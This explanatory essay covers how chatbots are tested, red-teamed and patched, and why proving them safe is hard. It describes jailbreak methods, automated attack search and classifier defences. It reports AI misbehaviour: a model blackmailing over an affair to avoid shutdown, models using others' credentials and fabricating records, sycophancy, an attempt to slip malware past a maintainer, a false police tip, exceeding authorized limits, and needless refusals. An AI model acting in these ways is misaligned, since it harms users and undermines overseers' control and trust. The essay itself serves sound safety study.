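# Testing and repairing chatbots compared with proving them safe

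## What is the difference between testing a chatbot and proving it safe?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. Its developer wants it to help with most requests but decline some. For example, it should explain how vaccines work but withhold a recipe for nerve gas. To make a chatbot decline such requests, developers mainly try to get it to misbehave, and when an attempt succeeds, they change something so that the same attempt no longer works. For some ordinary software, programmers can go further and prove mathematically that a stated kind of failure cannot happen. The two methods give different kinds of knowledge, partly because of how a chatbot comes to behave as it does.

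### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A programmer stops a cash machine from paying out more than the balance by writing an instruction that compares the requested amount with the balance. Anyone with the code can find and read that instruction. The large language model at the core of a chatbot contains no such instruction.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes how developers build a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Whenever the prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but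 has no particular tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

The refusals come from a later stage, post-training. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, set out the procedure that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model in 2022, which has four steps:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts.
2. Developers train the base model further on those pairs of prompt and answer, so that it begins to follow instructions.
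3. People rank several alternative answers to the same prompt, and developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how people would rate answers that nobody has rated.
4. The chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights towards whatever scores well.

If raters consistently prefer a polite refusal to a working recipe for a poison, refusals score well on similar prompts and the model produces more of them. Developers have since varied the procedure, for instance by having other models do much of the ranking, but the model still learns a tendency from examples. Developers have to find out how far that tendency extends beyond those examples.

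Developers also write guidelines for the raters, and some train the model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. But the model learns to follow the policy through training, so the policy's text is much better evidence of what the developer wants than of what the model will do. Reading the model's weights doesn't settle what it will do either. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us".

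Spelda and Stritecky therefore call this kind of training a way of adapting a model to a task, and deny that it guarantees safety. It would guarantee safety only if the raters' preferences removed all of the base model's unsafe abilities. But raters are sometimes inconsistent or confused, the reward model may generalize incorrectly from their rankings, and a model trained on so much text has more abilities than any set of examples can cover.

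### Testing and repair

Training leaves gaps, so developers look for them. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make an AI system misbehave in order to expose its faults. A developer might pay a chemist to spend a week trying to get the model to explain a synthesis it should withhold. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse, such as a message that gets instructions for a crime after the model has declined the plain request. A patch is a change the developer makes after finding a failure, whether to the model, its instructions, its filters or the list of people who may use it. For example, the developer might train the model again on the chemist's successful prompts, with refusals as the preferred answers. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful output or action, whether inside the model or around it, such as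 a second program that reads each reply and blocks the dangerous ones.

Most commercial chatbots have several safeguards. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it guards against misuse in hacking with refusals trained into the model, classifiers (programs that sort text into harmful and harmless) and a later search through the records for abuse. Before releasing its GPT-6 Astra model that month, OpenAI tested it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new automated attacks. It concluded that Astra was "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison covers only the attacks OpenAI tried, so Astra could still have other jailbreaks.

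### Why testers cannot try everything

Some things can be tested completely. A lock with three digits has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. At five seconds each, a person can try them all in under an hour and a half and then know for certain which ones open the lock, assuming it doesn't change in the meantime.

Testing every possible input quickly becomes impractical. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two whole numbers of 27 binary digits each. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, about 18 million billion, and although each took only some tens of microseconds, running them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they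 would ask for.

From this he concluded that testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ...", a remark programmers still repeat. The same sentence appears in Dijkstra's shorter working paper *Structured programming*, dated August 1969 like the notes. Taken literally, the remark is too strong. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that when the set of inputs is finite, trying every one does prove a program correct. This works for the lock, but the multiplier, though also finite, has too many inputs to try.

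Testing every possible input is far less feasible for a chatbot. If its vocabulary has 100,000 (10⁵) tokens, there are (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens, about the length of a short sentence, because each token can be any of the 10⁵. A machine that tried a billion prompts every second would need about 3 × 10⁸³ years to try them all. Real prompts can run to thousands of tokens, and a conversation can have many turns. Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that was refused once may get a different response the next time.

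Most of those 10¹⁰⁰ prompts are gibberish, but they still count because attackers can use text that no ordinary person would type. Spelda and Stritecky cite a method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, in which a program searched for text that would break a model's refusals. The text it found worked against a range of models.

Testing a sample of prompts can be useful even when the number of possible prompts is huge, just as a pollster can learn a good deal about millions of voters from a fair sample of a thousand. But an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. A failure that only one ordinary user in a hundred million would run into is unlikely to show up in a sample, yet an attacker may spend a month looking for it.

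### What a proof looks like

Dijkstra's solution was to stop treating the program as a black box. Feeding in inputs and watching the outputs only samples the program's behavior, but someone who can see how the program works may be able to reason about all its inputs together.

One of his own examples shows how. The program is supposed to find the remainder when one whole number, a, is divided by another, d. It doubles d until the result is larger than a. Then it halves that result repeatedly until it gets back to d, and after each halving it subtracts the current value from what is left of a, unless the value is larger. For 100 divided by 7, doubling gives 14, 28, 56 and 112. On the way back down, the program subtracts 56 from 100 to leave 44, then 28 to leave 16, then 14 to leave 2. Since 7 is larger than 2, the program leaves 2, which is the correct remainder.

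That was a test of one case. A proof first needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Here, the final number must be at least 0 and less than d, and must differ from a by a multiple of d. When the doubling stops, what is left is smaller than the current value. After the current value is halved, what is left may no longer be smaller than it, but is still less than twice the new value. If what is left is at least as large as the new value, the program subtracts that value, and what is left is smaller again. Otherwise, it is already smaller. So after every round what is left is smaller than the current value, and since the last value is d, the result is less than d. The program only subtracts d multiplied by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the result differs from a by a multiple of d. The program also stops, because the doubling must eventually pass a and the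 same number of halvings leads back to d.

These few sentences cover every a from 0 upwards and every d above 0, which is infinitely many pairs, without anyone running the program. Dijkstra did his proof by hand. In formal verification, people write such a proof in a language exact enough for a computer to check each step, for example to prove that a sorting program always returns its list in order. A formal guarantee is the conclusion of the proof. For the division program, it would be that the answer is the correct remainder for all these values of a and d, provided the computer's arithmetic is exact.

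Proving a program correct depends on people being able to follow it. Dijkstra warned that the work of proving might explode as programs grew, and he wanted programmers to build them from the start in a form that made proofs manageable. But a language model's weights come from a training algorithm, and nobody writes them, let alone with a proof in mind.

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who calls a chatbot safe after an evaluation may mean "we found no failure", "failures are rarer than this rate" or "no failure is possible under these assumptions". People easily switch between these claims, though each needs different support.

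"We found no failure" describes only past tests. It is true whether the testers saw nothing harmful after three prompts or a million, and by itself it implies nothing about the next prompt. A failure that testers can reproduce, however, shows that the model is capable of failing in that way.

The claim "failures are rarer than this rate" extends from the prompts that testers tried to others like them, and it can be well founded. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that where harm would be common, its absence from even a modest test is real evidence, though rarer harms require more trials. The trials must also be roughly independent and resemble what the chatbot will meet in use. Even then, Kaur points out, the rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers tried to bring out the harm, how they drew their sample, what threat they had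 in mind and what they counted as harmful.

A published harm rate means little without its scoring rule, because the choice of judge can change the result substantially. *X-AgentRed* (2026) tested AI assistants that act for a user across several online services, and used two language models to judge the same scenarios. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the assistant, Claude Opus 5 counted harm in 46.0% of scenarios and GPT-5.6 counted it in 23.6%. The rate was 19.6% if both judges had to agree and 50.0% if either was enough. The choice of judge also changed how the assistants compared. By Opus 5's count, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm almost three times as often as Claude Opus 4.8 (16.4%), but by GPT-5.6's count the two were four percentage points apart.

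A proof supports the claim that no failure is possible under its assumptions. Of the three claims, only this one rules out failure on every input, including those nobody has tried. Some formal guarantees are weaker and only put an upper limit on the probability of a violation. These limits look like measured failure rates, but they are derived from premises that readers can inspect, not merely from counting failures in a sample.

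### What a proof leaves out

The qualification "under these assumptions" is important in practice. Dijkstra's division program needs exact arithmetic on whole numbers up to twice a, so the proof does not apply on a computer that cannot hold numbers that large. He also admitted to a mistake of his own. While implementing the programming language ALGOL 60, he and his colleagues decided that the computer should treat two numbers as equal even if they differed in the last digit. It was then possible for a to equal b, and b to equal c, without a equalling c. A valid proof that relied on the ordinary law of equality would not have held on that machine. They soon reversed the decision.

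A proof also doesn't cover anything its specification omits. For example, a filter might withhold any chatbot reply that contains a word from a forbidden list. A programmer could prove that no forbidden word ever reaches the user, and the proof would hold for all 10¹⁰⁰ short prompts and every longer one. But the chatbot could still use other words to explain how to make the poison.

People want a chatbot not to help anyone do serious harm, but nobody has stated that requirement precisely enough to start a proof from it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about the weaknesses of national plans against biological attack. The answer could help a teacher, an official responsible for defence, or an attacker. A specification based only on the words could not distinguish these cases, because the words are the same in each. It would also have to cover the harm, which would require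 a mathematical description of the people and the world outside the chatbot.

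## How do developers stress-test a chatbot before release?

Developers can't prove a chatbot safe, so they look for its failures by trying to provoke them. This method is older than chatbots. In American war games during the Cold War, a "red" team played the Soviet side and attacked its colleagues' plans. Companies later began paying hackers to break into their networks and explain how they got in.

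AI developers borrowed both the idea and the name of red teaming. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than 50 outside experts in subjects such as cybersecurity and biological risk tried to make it behave dangerously. Anthropic also brought in outsiders early. Its *Red teaming and model evaluations* mentions the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested for dangerous abilities, such as gathering resources, self-copying and becoming hard to shut down. But in October 2023, Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* warned that many existing tests were poor indicators of what a model could do or how safe it was.

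### The steps of a test

Testers begin by choosing a specific harm, such as helping an untrained person make nerve gas, because "Is this chatbot safe?" is too vague to test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations from November, distinguishes safety evaluations from tests of ability. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. A chatbot may therefore know enough chemistry to be dangerous and still pass if it doesn't reveal the dangerous information.

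The developer then recruits people who understand the harm. A chemist, unlike most programmers, can tell a working synthesis from one that only looks plausible. The Indian newspaper Business Standard lists psychologists, biologists and political scientists among the experts Anthropic wants to involve. The experts suggest realistic situations and decide what a good answer would be, while technical staff work out how to sample and score the answers.

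Next, the developer decides what the testers may use and for how long. They may get the finished product with all its filters, or the model with some safeguards switched off, which shows how well its trained refusals work on their own. Testing with safeguards off can be dangerous if the model can act on the internet. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. It now monitors in real time the web-search tests that still need a connection.

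Outside testers also depend on what the company lets them see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it gave this access because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of that material would help attackers, and some is commercially sensitive. METR will publish its own conclusions. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

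Testers then spend much of their effort on elicitation, which means bringing out behavior or abilities that a model has but does not show by default. Anthropic says the main method for earlier models was a single prompt followed by a single response. But people who want harmful information often ask for it gradually, and a model that responds well to the first message may provide it by the fifth. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a conversation about a romance scam, in which each question might look harmless but together they reveal an intention to target vulnerable people.

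Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user. The simulated user reacts to what the chatbot writes, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The chatbot fails the whole conversation if it gives one inappropriate answer, which makes this a much harder test than a single question. If a chatbot had a 1% chance of going wrong at each turn, independently of the others, it would fail about 18% of 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18).

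### Scoring the answers

People can't read all the conversations that such tests produce, so developers usually have another language model grade them. According to Business Standard, Anthropic found that these graders may overlook harmful information, favor longer answers or prefer models from their own developer. A grader may also pass an answer because it contains a warning, even though harmful information follows the warning. Anthropic recommends comparing a grader's verdicts with those of human experts before relying on the grader. In its guidance on testing for users' well-being, Anthropic also suggests splitting a vague overall score into several pass-or-fail questions.

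Even an accurate grader is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. A chatbot that refused every question about suicide would score very well on a test that counted refusals, but it would be useless to a person in crisis who needed support and a way to reach human help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

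Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* reports how often several models respond appropriately to risky requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of requests that involved a clear risk, against 97.2% for the older Opus 4.1, so it made half as many mistakes. Its refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, to 0.075% from none for Opus 4.1. If a developer published only the first figure, readers couldn't tell whether the model had become better at recognizing danger or had just started refusing more.

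When the testers report their results, Anthropic asks them to state the statistical uncertainty, so that readers don't mistake noise for progress, and to record the set-up in enough detail for others to repeat the test. If the testers have found a failure, the developer changes something and tests again. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company often turns a failure into a fixed set of tasks, which it runs on later models to see whether the problem has come back.

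### Experts, programs and the public

A fixed set of tasks mostly catches known failures. To find new ones, developers use experts, programs and members of the public, each of which tends to find different failures.

Experts are scarce and expensive, but they can follow up on an odd answer and judge whether it would work in the real world. Programs are much cheaper per attempt. OpenAI uses "auditor agents", which are AI systems that look for misbehavior. It gives them a lot of computing power and lets them change the task after each attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a job, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI checks what the agents find before building a test on it.

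Developers get the public to test chatbots through open competitions and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the faults they report. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* mentions that Anthropic runs an invitation-only bounty for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request. Hundreds of people will try things that a small team would never think of, and the company pays for results rather than hours. But it can't control what they try, so a month with few reports may only mean that the best attackers were busy elsewhere.

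Programs may now be better than bounty participants at finding some jailbreaks. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a method that found jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons safeguard classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company compared its automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, and marked the goal as completed on October 6, almost three months early. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* adds that the system beat the human participants in all but one of the tests and found weaknesses within 48 hours. Anthropic both built the system and judged the comparison, which covered only one kind of safeguard. A program might do much worse where only a specialist can recognize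 the harm.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But the time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. This is an improvement because many casual attackers would give up sooner. Seven hours is still less than one working day for a determined group with the right skills, and a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically reduces the human effort required.

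### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company switched off some of the filters around its models for the tests, so the results describe the models more than the products people were using.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. In one test, the model had to keep a password secret, and both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 scored perfectly. In another test, Opus 4 recognized a trick but quoted the password while explaining that it would not reveal it. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini overall, but in one jailbreak test they matched o3 after OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's errors.

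In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic automated most of their probing by having a version of Claude play the user and invent unusual situations. Their misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, including for advice on planning terrorist attacks, when the instructions at the start of the conversation encouraged it. A plain request was usually enough. The more cautious o3 needlessly refused in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

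The longer conversations also exposed a failure that testers would have missed if they had asked only one question. When a simulated user described apparently delusional beliefs, the models generally began by disagreeing and suggesting that the user get help. After the user ignored this for a few turns, some models became encouraging.

Both companies warned against treating the results as a ranking. For one test, OpenAI's human testers had found the conversations by working with particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed the same messages to Claude. Claude did well, but nobody had spent the same time looking for Claude's own weaknesses. Bowman and colleagues say the absolute values of their scores are not meaningful, because the scores depend heavily on which behaviors their program looked for, and the program started from a "fairly arbitrary set of 250 seed prompts".

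The two companies set up Claude differently. OpenAI mostly let it reason in writing before answering, while Anthropic's auditing program tested it without that step. Reasoning can improve or worsen the results, and Claude did better without it in one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests.

### How testers can get the result they are looking for

Testers who keep adjusting a scenario may eventually produce the failure they want. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* points out that the researchers had set out to get blackmail and tried repeatedly. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said that whenever the model found a harmless way out, they changed the scenario to remove it.

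The UK institute criticized many tests of this kind in July 2025 for lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Lynch's defense was that people needed to see what the risks look like. He has a point, but the number of rounds it took to get blackmail matters a great deal for estimating how often it would happen in ordinary use, and most news coverage left that number out.

The format of a question can affect a test's result as much as the tester's persistence. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) points out that many people who can't name the capital of Laos can pick it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Similarly, she argues, a model that can spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed. Developers sometimes have to rely on such indirect evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

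### From test results to a release

When a developer releases an important model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document that describes the model's tests and their results. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, includes an exercise in which people with biological expertise worked on difficult tasks with the model's help. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its main results:

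- One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of its 16 participants, 13 said that they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. In a second scenario, about rare earths, 14 of 16 said so.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4.
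- No report, with this model or any before it, had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The model was good at searching the literature and analyzing data, but it often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk, which would have called for a stronger response. Besides deciding whether to release the model, Anthropic had to decide who should get which safeguards. It released the model in two forms, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, and Mythos 5.2 had looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

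Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on biology but complains that outsiders can't tell what estimate would have changed it. This is a serious weakness, because the estimate of time saved had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5, and without a limit fixed in advance, readers can't tell whether 15 days is close to the threshold or far below it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It argues that the companies publish results that often look strong but usually don't explain why those results mean the model is safe.

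Mowshowitz also rejects Anthropic's conclusion that the model does not speed up the company's own AI research enough to cross the relevant threshold. A few days before Anthropic's decision, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for a more advanced internal model, but Mowshowitz considers the two models close enough in ability that Anthropic could not be confident in its conclusion. Independent testers can give the public a reason to doubt a developer's decision, but the developer still makes it.

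Sometimes the tests lead a developer to hold a model back. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had made a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, but the company did not release it to the public. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, explains that the model could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser, so Anthropic gave it only to cybersecurity firms, which could use it to fix the flaws. By his account, the model was also very good at refusing harmful requests and made few needless refusals, but Anthropic held it back because people could misuse its abilities.

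Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do in internal tests. Such a result is easier to act on than a test in which no harmful behavior appeared, because OpenAI already had examples of the model overstepping its limits. OpenAI writes that the system cards for its later GPT-6.2 models include tests of whether a model ignores an explicit refusal of permission or attacks computer systems outside its assigned task.

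## What is changed when a failure is found, and why do failures return?

A developer that finds a serious failure before release can hold the model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. After release, the developer has to repair the chatbot while people are using it, and the quickest repair rarely lasts.

Suppose a user reports that a chatbot gave her working instructions for making a poisonous gas. The developer's staff first repeat the conversation several times, because the chatbot may refuse on one run and comply on the next. They also vary the wording to find out whether the failure depends on one odd phrase or occurs with similar requests in general. They can then patch the failure by editing the instructions that the model reads before each conversation, restoring an earlier version of the model, training the model further on the failed conversation, changing the filters around it,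 or limiting who may use it. Developers often combine these, using a quick patch to contain the problem while they work on a slower one.

### Editing the instructions or withdrawing the model

The quickest patch is usually a change to the system prompt, which is text the developer places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. A sentence forbidding instructions for making toxic gases takes minutes to write and doesn't require changing any weights. But the model follows the system prompt only because training gave it a tendency to follow instructions, and that tendency can fail just as its tendency to refuse can. A broadly worded sentence can also cause new mistakes, such as refusing to tell people which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

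Telling a model to stop doesn't always work. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a summer 2026 test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to trick a software maintainer into accepting malware. Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people. These corrections came mid-task rather than in a system prompt, but both methods rely on the model's tendency to follow instructions.

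On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company could see the problem in early use. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults across the service.

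OpenAI said early on that several changes had each looked good alone but worked badly together. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new reward probably favored flattery. Together, the changes also weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and began adding tests for flattery to its release process.

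Withdrawing an update is a dependable patch because the developer has already seen how the old version behaves with millions of users. But it also discards any improvements the update made and leaves the cause of the failure in place for the next update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI therefore also promised changes to training and system prompts. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted there was an easy fix, since research suggested that removing flattery completely would take more substantial changes to how developers build and train models.

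### Training on the failed cases

A slower patch is to train the model again on the prompts that got it to describe the poisonous gas. Spelda and Stritecky point out that developers can repeat this cycle of testing and training several times, before and after release. They have to test each new version because changing the weights can affect answers about other subjects.

Developers tend to be cautious about what they say a fix will achieve. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic said it was changing its training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior", which is weaker than promising that it won't happen again.

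Further training can also fail because the reward model is wrong. If the reward model gives a high score to the recipe for the gas, another round of training may make the chatbot more likely to provide it. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that tests for this problem. A language model writes harmful requests that look legitimate by combining a topic, an assumed identity for the user, a task and a justification. It also writes a harmful answer and a safe answer to each request. The system then checks whether the chatbot complies and whether the reward model prefers the harmful answer. When a combination exposes a weakness, the system uses its parts more often in later requests.

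Liang and colleagues repaired the reward model before the chatbot, so that the chatbot would learn from corrected scores. They mixed the failures with ordinary examples of helpful answers and with harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. In the first round, the system took nine hours to produce 4,000 samples and found a vulnerability in 63.5% of its attempts. The repair took another four hours. When they attacked the repaired model, the rate had fallen to 4.3%.

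The repair also helped on tests that the system had not written. The model's safety score on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, rose from 75% to 95%. Training on a standard safety dataset of 10,800 examples raised it only to 88%, so training on the model's own failures worked better and took fewer than half as many examples. An AI model judged the answers, and three security researchers checked 100 of them. They agreed with every "safe" verdict and 96% of the "unsafe" ones.

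This is good evidence that a developer can quickly remove most failures of a particular kind. It is much less clear how far the result extends to commercial chatbots. The repaired model had only 1.7 billion weights, tiny by current standards, and the experiment covered single text messages, not long conversations, images or tools. Liang and colleagues say they did not design the method to stop attacks such as the automatically generated text of Zou and colleagues. Even against the attacks the method was designed for, a 4.3% failure rate would mean about 170 failures in another 4,000 attempts.

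Liang and colleagues argue that developers should not necessarily try to remove those last failures. Many involved ambiguous requests, where people could disagree about whether an answer was helpful or harmful, and a model trained to refuse all such requests would also refuse many harmless ones. They did not test this by training a model until it had no failures, but one of their experiments is consistent with their argument. When they trained a model without examples of harmless requests that looked suspicious, its safety score on another test rose from 97% to 99%, but needless refusals on a set of harmless questions rose from 10% to 19%.

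AI systems can now do much of this repair work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) links to a later study in which Claude, without human direction, trained other models to do better on public tests of 10 kinds of misbehavior. Claude found a fix for all 10 that did not reduce the models' other abilities. Such automation reduces the human work needed for each patch, but a better score on the test that guided the training is weak evidence that the fault is gone in situations outside the test.

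### Filters around the model

A filter, usually a classifier, lets a developer block the recipe for the gas without retraining the chatbot. But it will also block some harmless conversations, and it uses computing power on every message, even though the great majority are unobjectionable.

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for this kind of safeguard. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should allow and block. In Anthropic's example, the list allows a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. A language model used the list to write many harmful and harmless conversations, which the researchers translated and reworded for variety. They then trained one classifier to read users' messages and another to read the chatbot's answer as it appears. The second classifier can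 stop an answer partway through. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can add a rule to the list and generate new training examples.

To test a prototype filter, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 183 active participants succeeded, though Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent about 4,720 hours trying (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). One report looked like a success at first, but the classifier had caught the harmful answer, and a fault in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens through. A filter therefore depends on the code around the classifier as well as on the classifier's judgment.

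The prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 automatically written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the scoring rule counts as successful, from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of users' ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the system needed 23.7% more computing power.

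Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public for a week in February 2025. In about 3,700 hours, 339 people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The participants had an advantage over real attackers, because an automatic grader showed them when an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In real use, it could have watched for people who kept triggering them and patched the weakness. Still, the classifiers had stopped over 95% of a fixed set of attacks, but failed within a week against people who could learn from their mistakes.

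Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced part of the problem to the filter's use of separate classifiers for questions and answers. An answer that looks innocent by itself can look dangerous when read with the question that produced it. They replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange" classifier that reads each answer together with its question. This made serious jailbreaks rarer but required 50% more computation.

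Anthropic reduced the computing power needed to check conversations by splitting the check into two stages. A classifier that needs little computing power reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one, so a false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computing power but doesn't cause a refusal. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to internal numbers the chatbot has already calculated while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% to the computing power required.

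Cunningham and colleagues compared the four designs by counting serious jailbreaks, meaning attacks that answered more than five of the eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts by testers | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, two separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
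| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and convincing. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found only one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. But the final system's lead over the two earlier designs depends on very few discoveries. If testers had found two serious jailbreaks instead of one, its rate of serious jailbreaks would have been about 0.010 per thousand attempts, slightly worse than the other two at just under 0.009.

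The reduction in needless refusals also depends on which figure for the older system is used. Anthropic says the new system refuses 87% fewer harmless requests, comparing its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the first version. The reduction is about a third when measured against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for their own copy of the older system. If a chatbot received 100 million harmless requests a day, it would refuse 380,000 of them at a rate of 0.38% and 50,000 at 0.05%.

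Bounty participants had also found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system without the probe. Expert testers outside the bounty found some, but needed a lot of effort and automated tools. A filter can still be worthwhile even if experts can defeat it, partly because the jailbreaks that get through often make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had worked on the older system and measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under each. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An amateur who got past the filter might therefore receive a recipe with serious errors. The gap between the two figures worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced accuracy less.

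### Limiting who can use it

If a developer can't repair a failure quickly, it can reduce the number of people who can cause it. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing sexualized images of real women and children without their consent. Fortune (2026) reported on January 9 that xAI had limited image generation to paying subscribers, whom the company could in theory identify more easily if they misused the feature. The change took effect at once for most users, but it did not stop the model from making the images. Experts, regulators and victims told Fortune that it was no solution.

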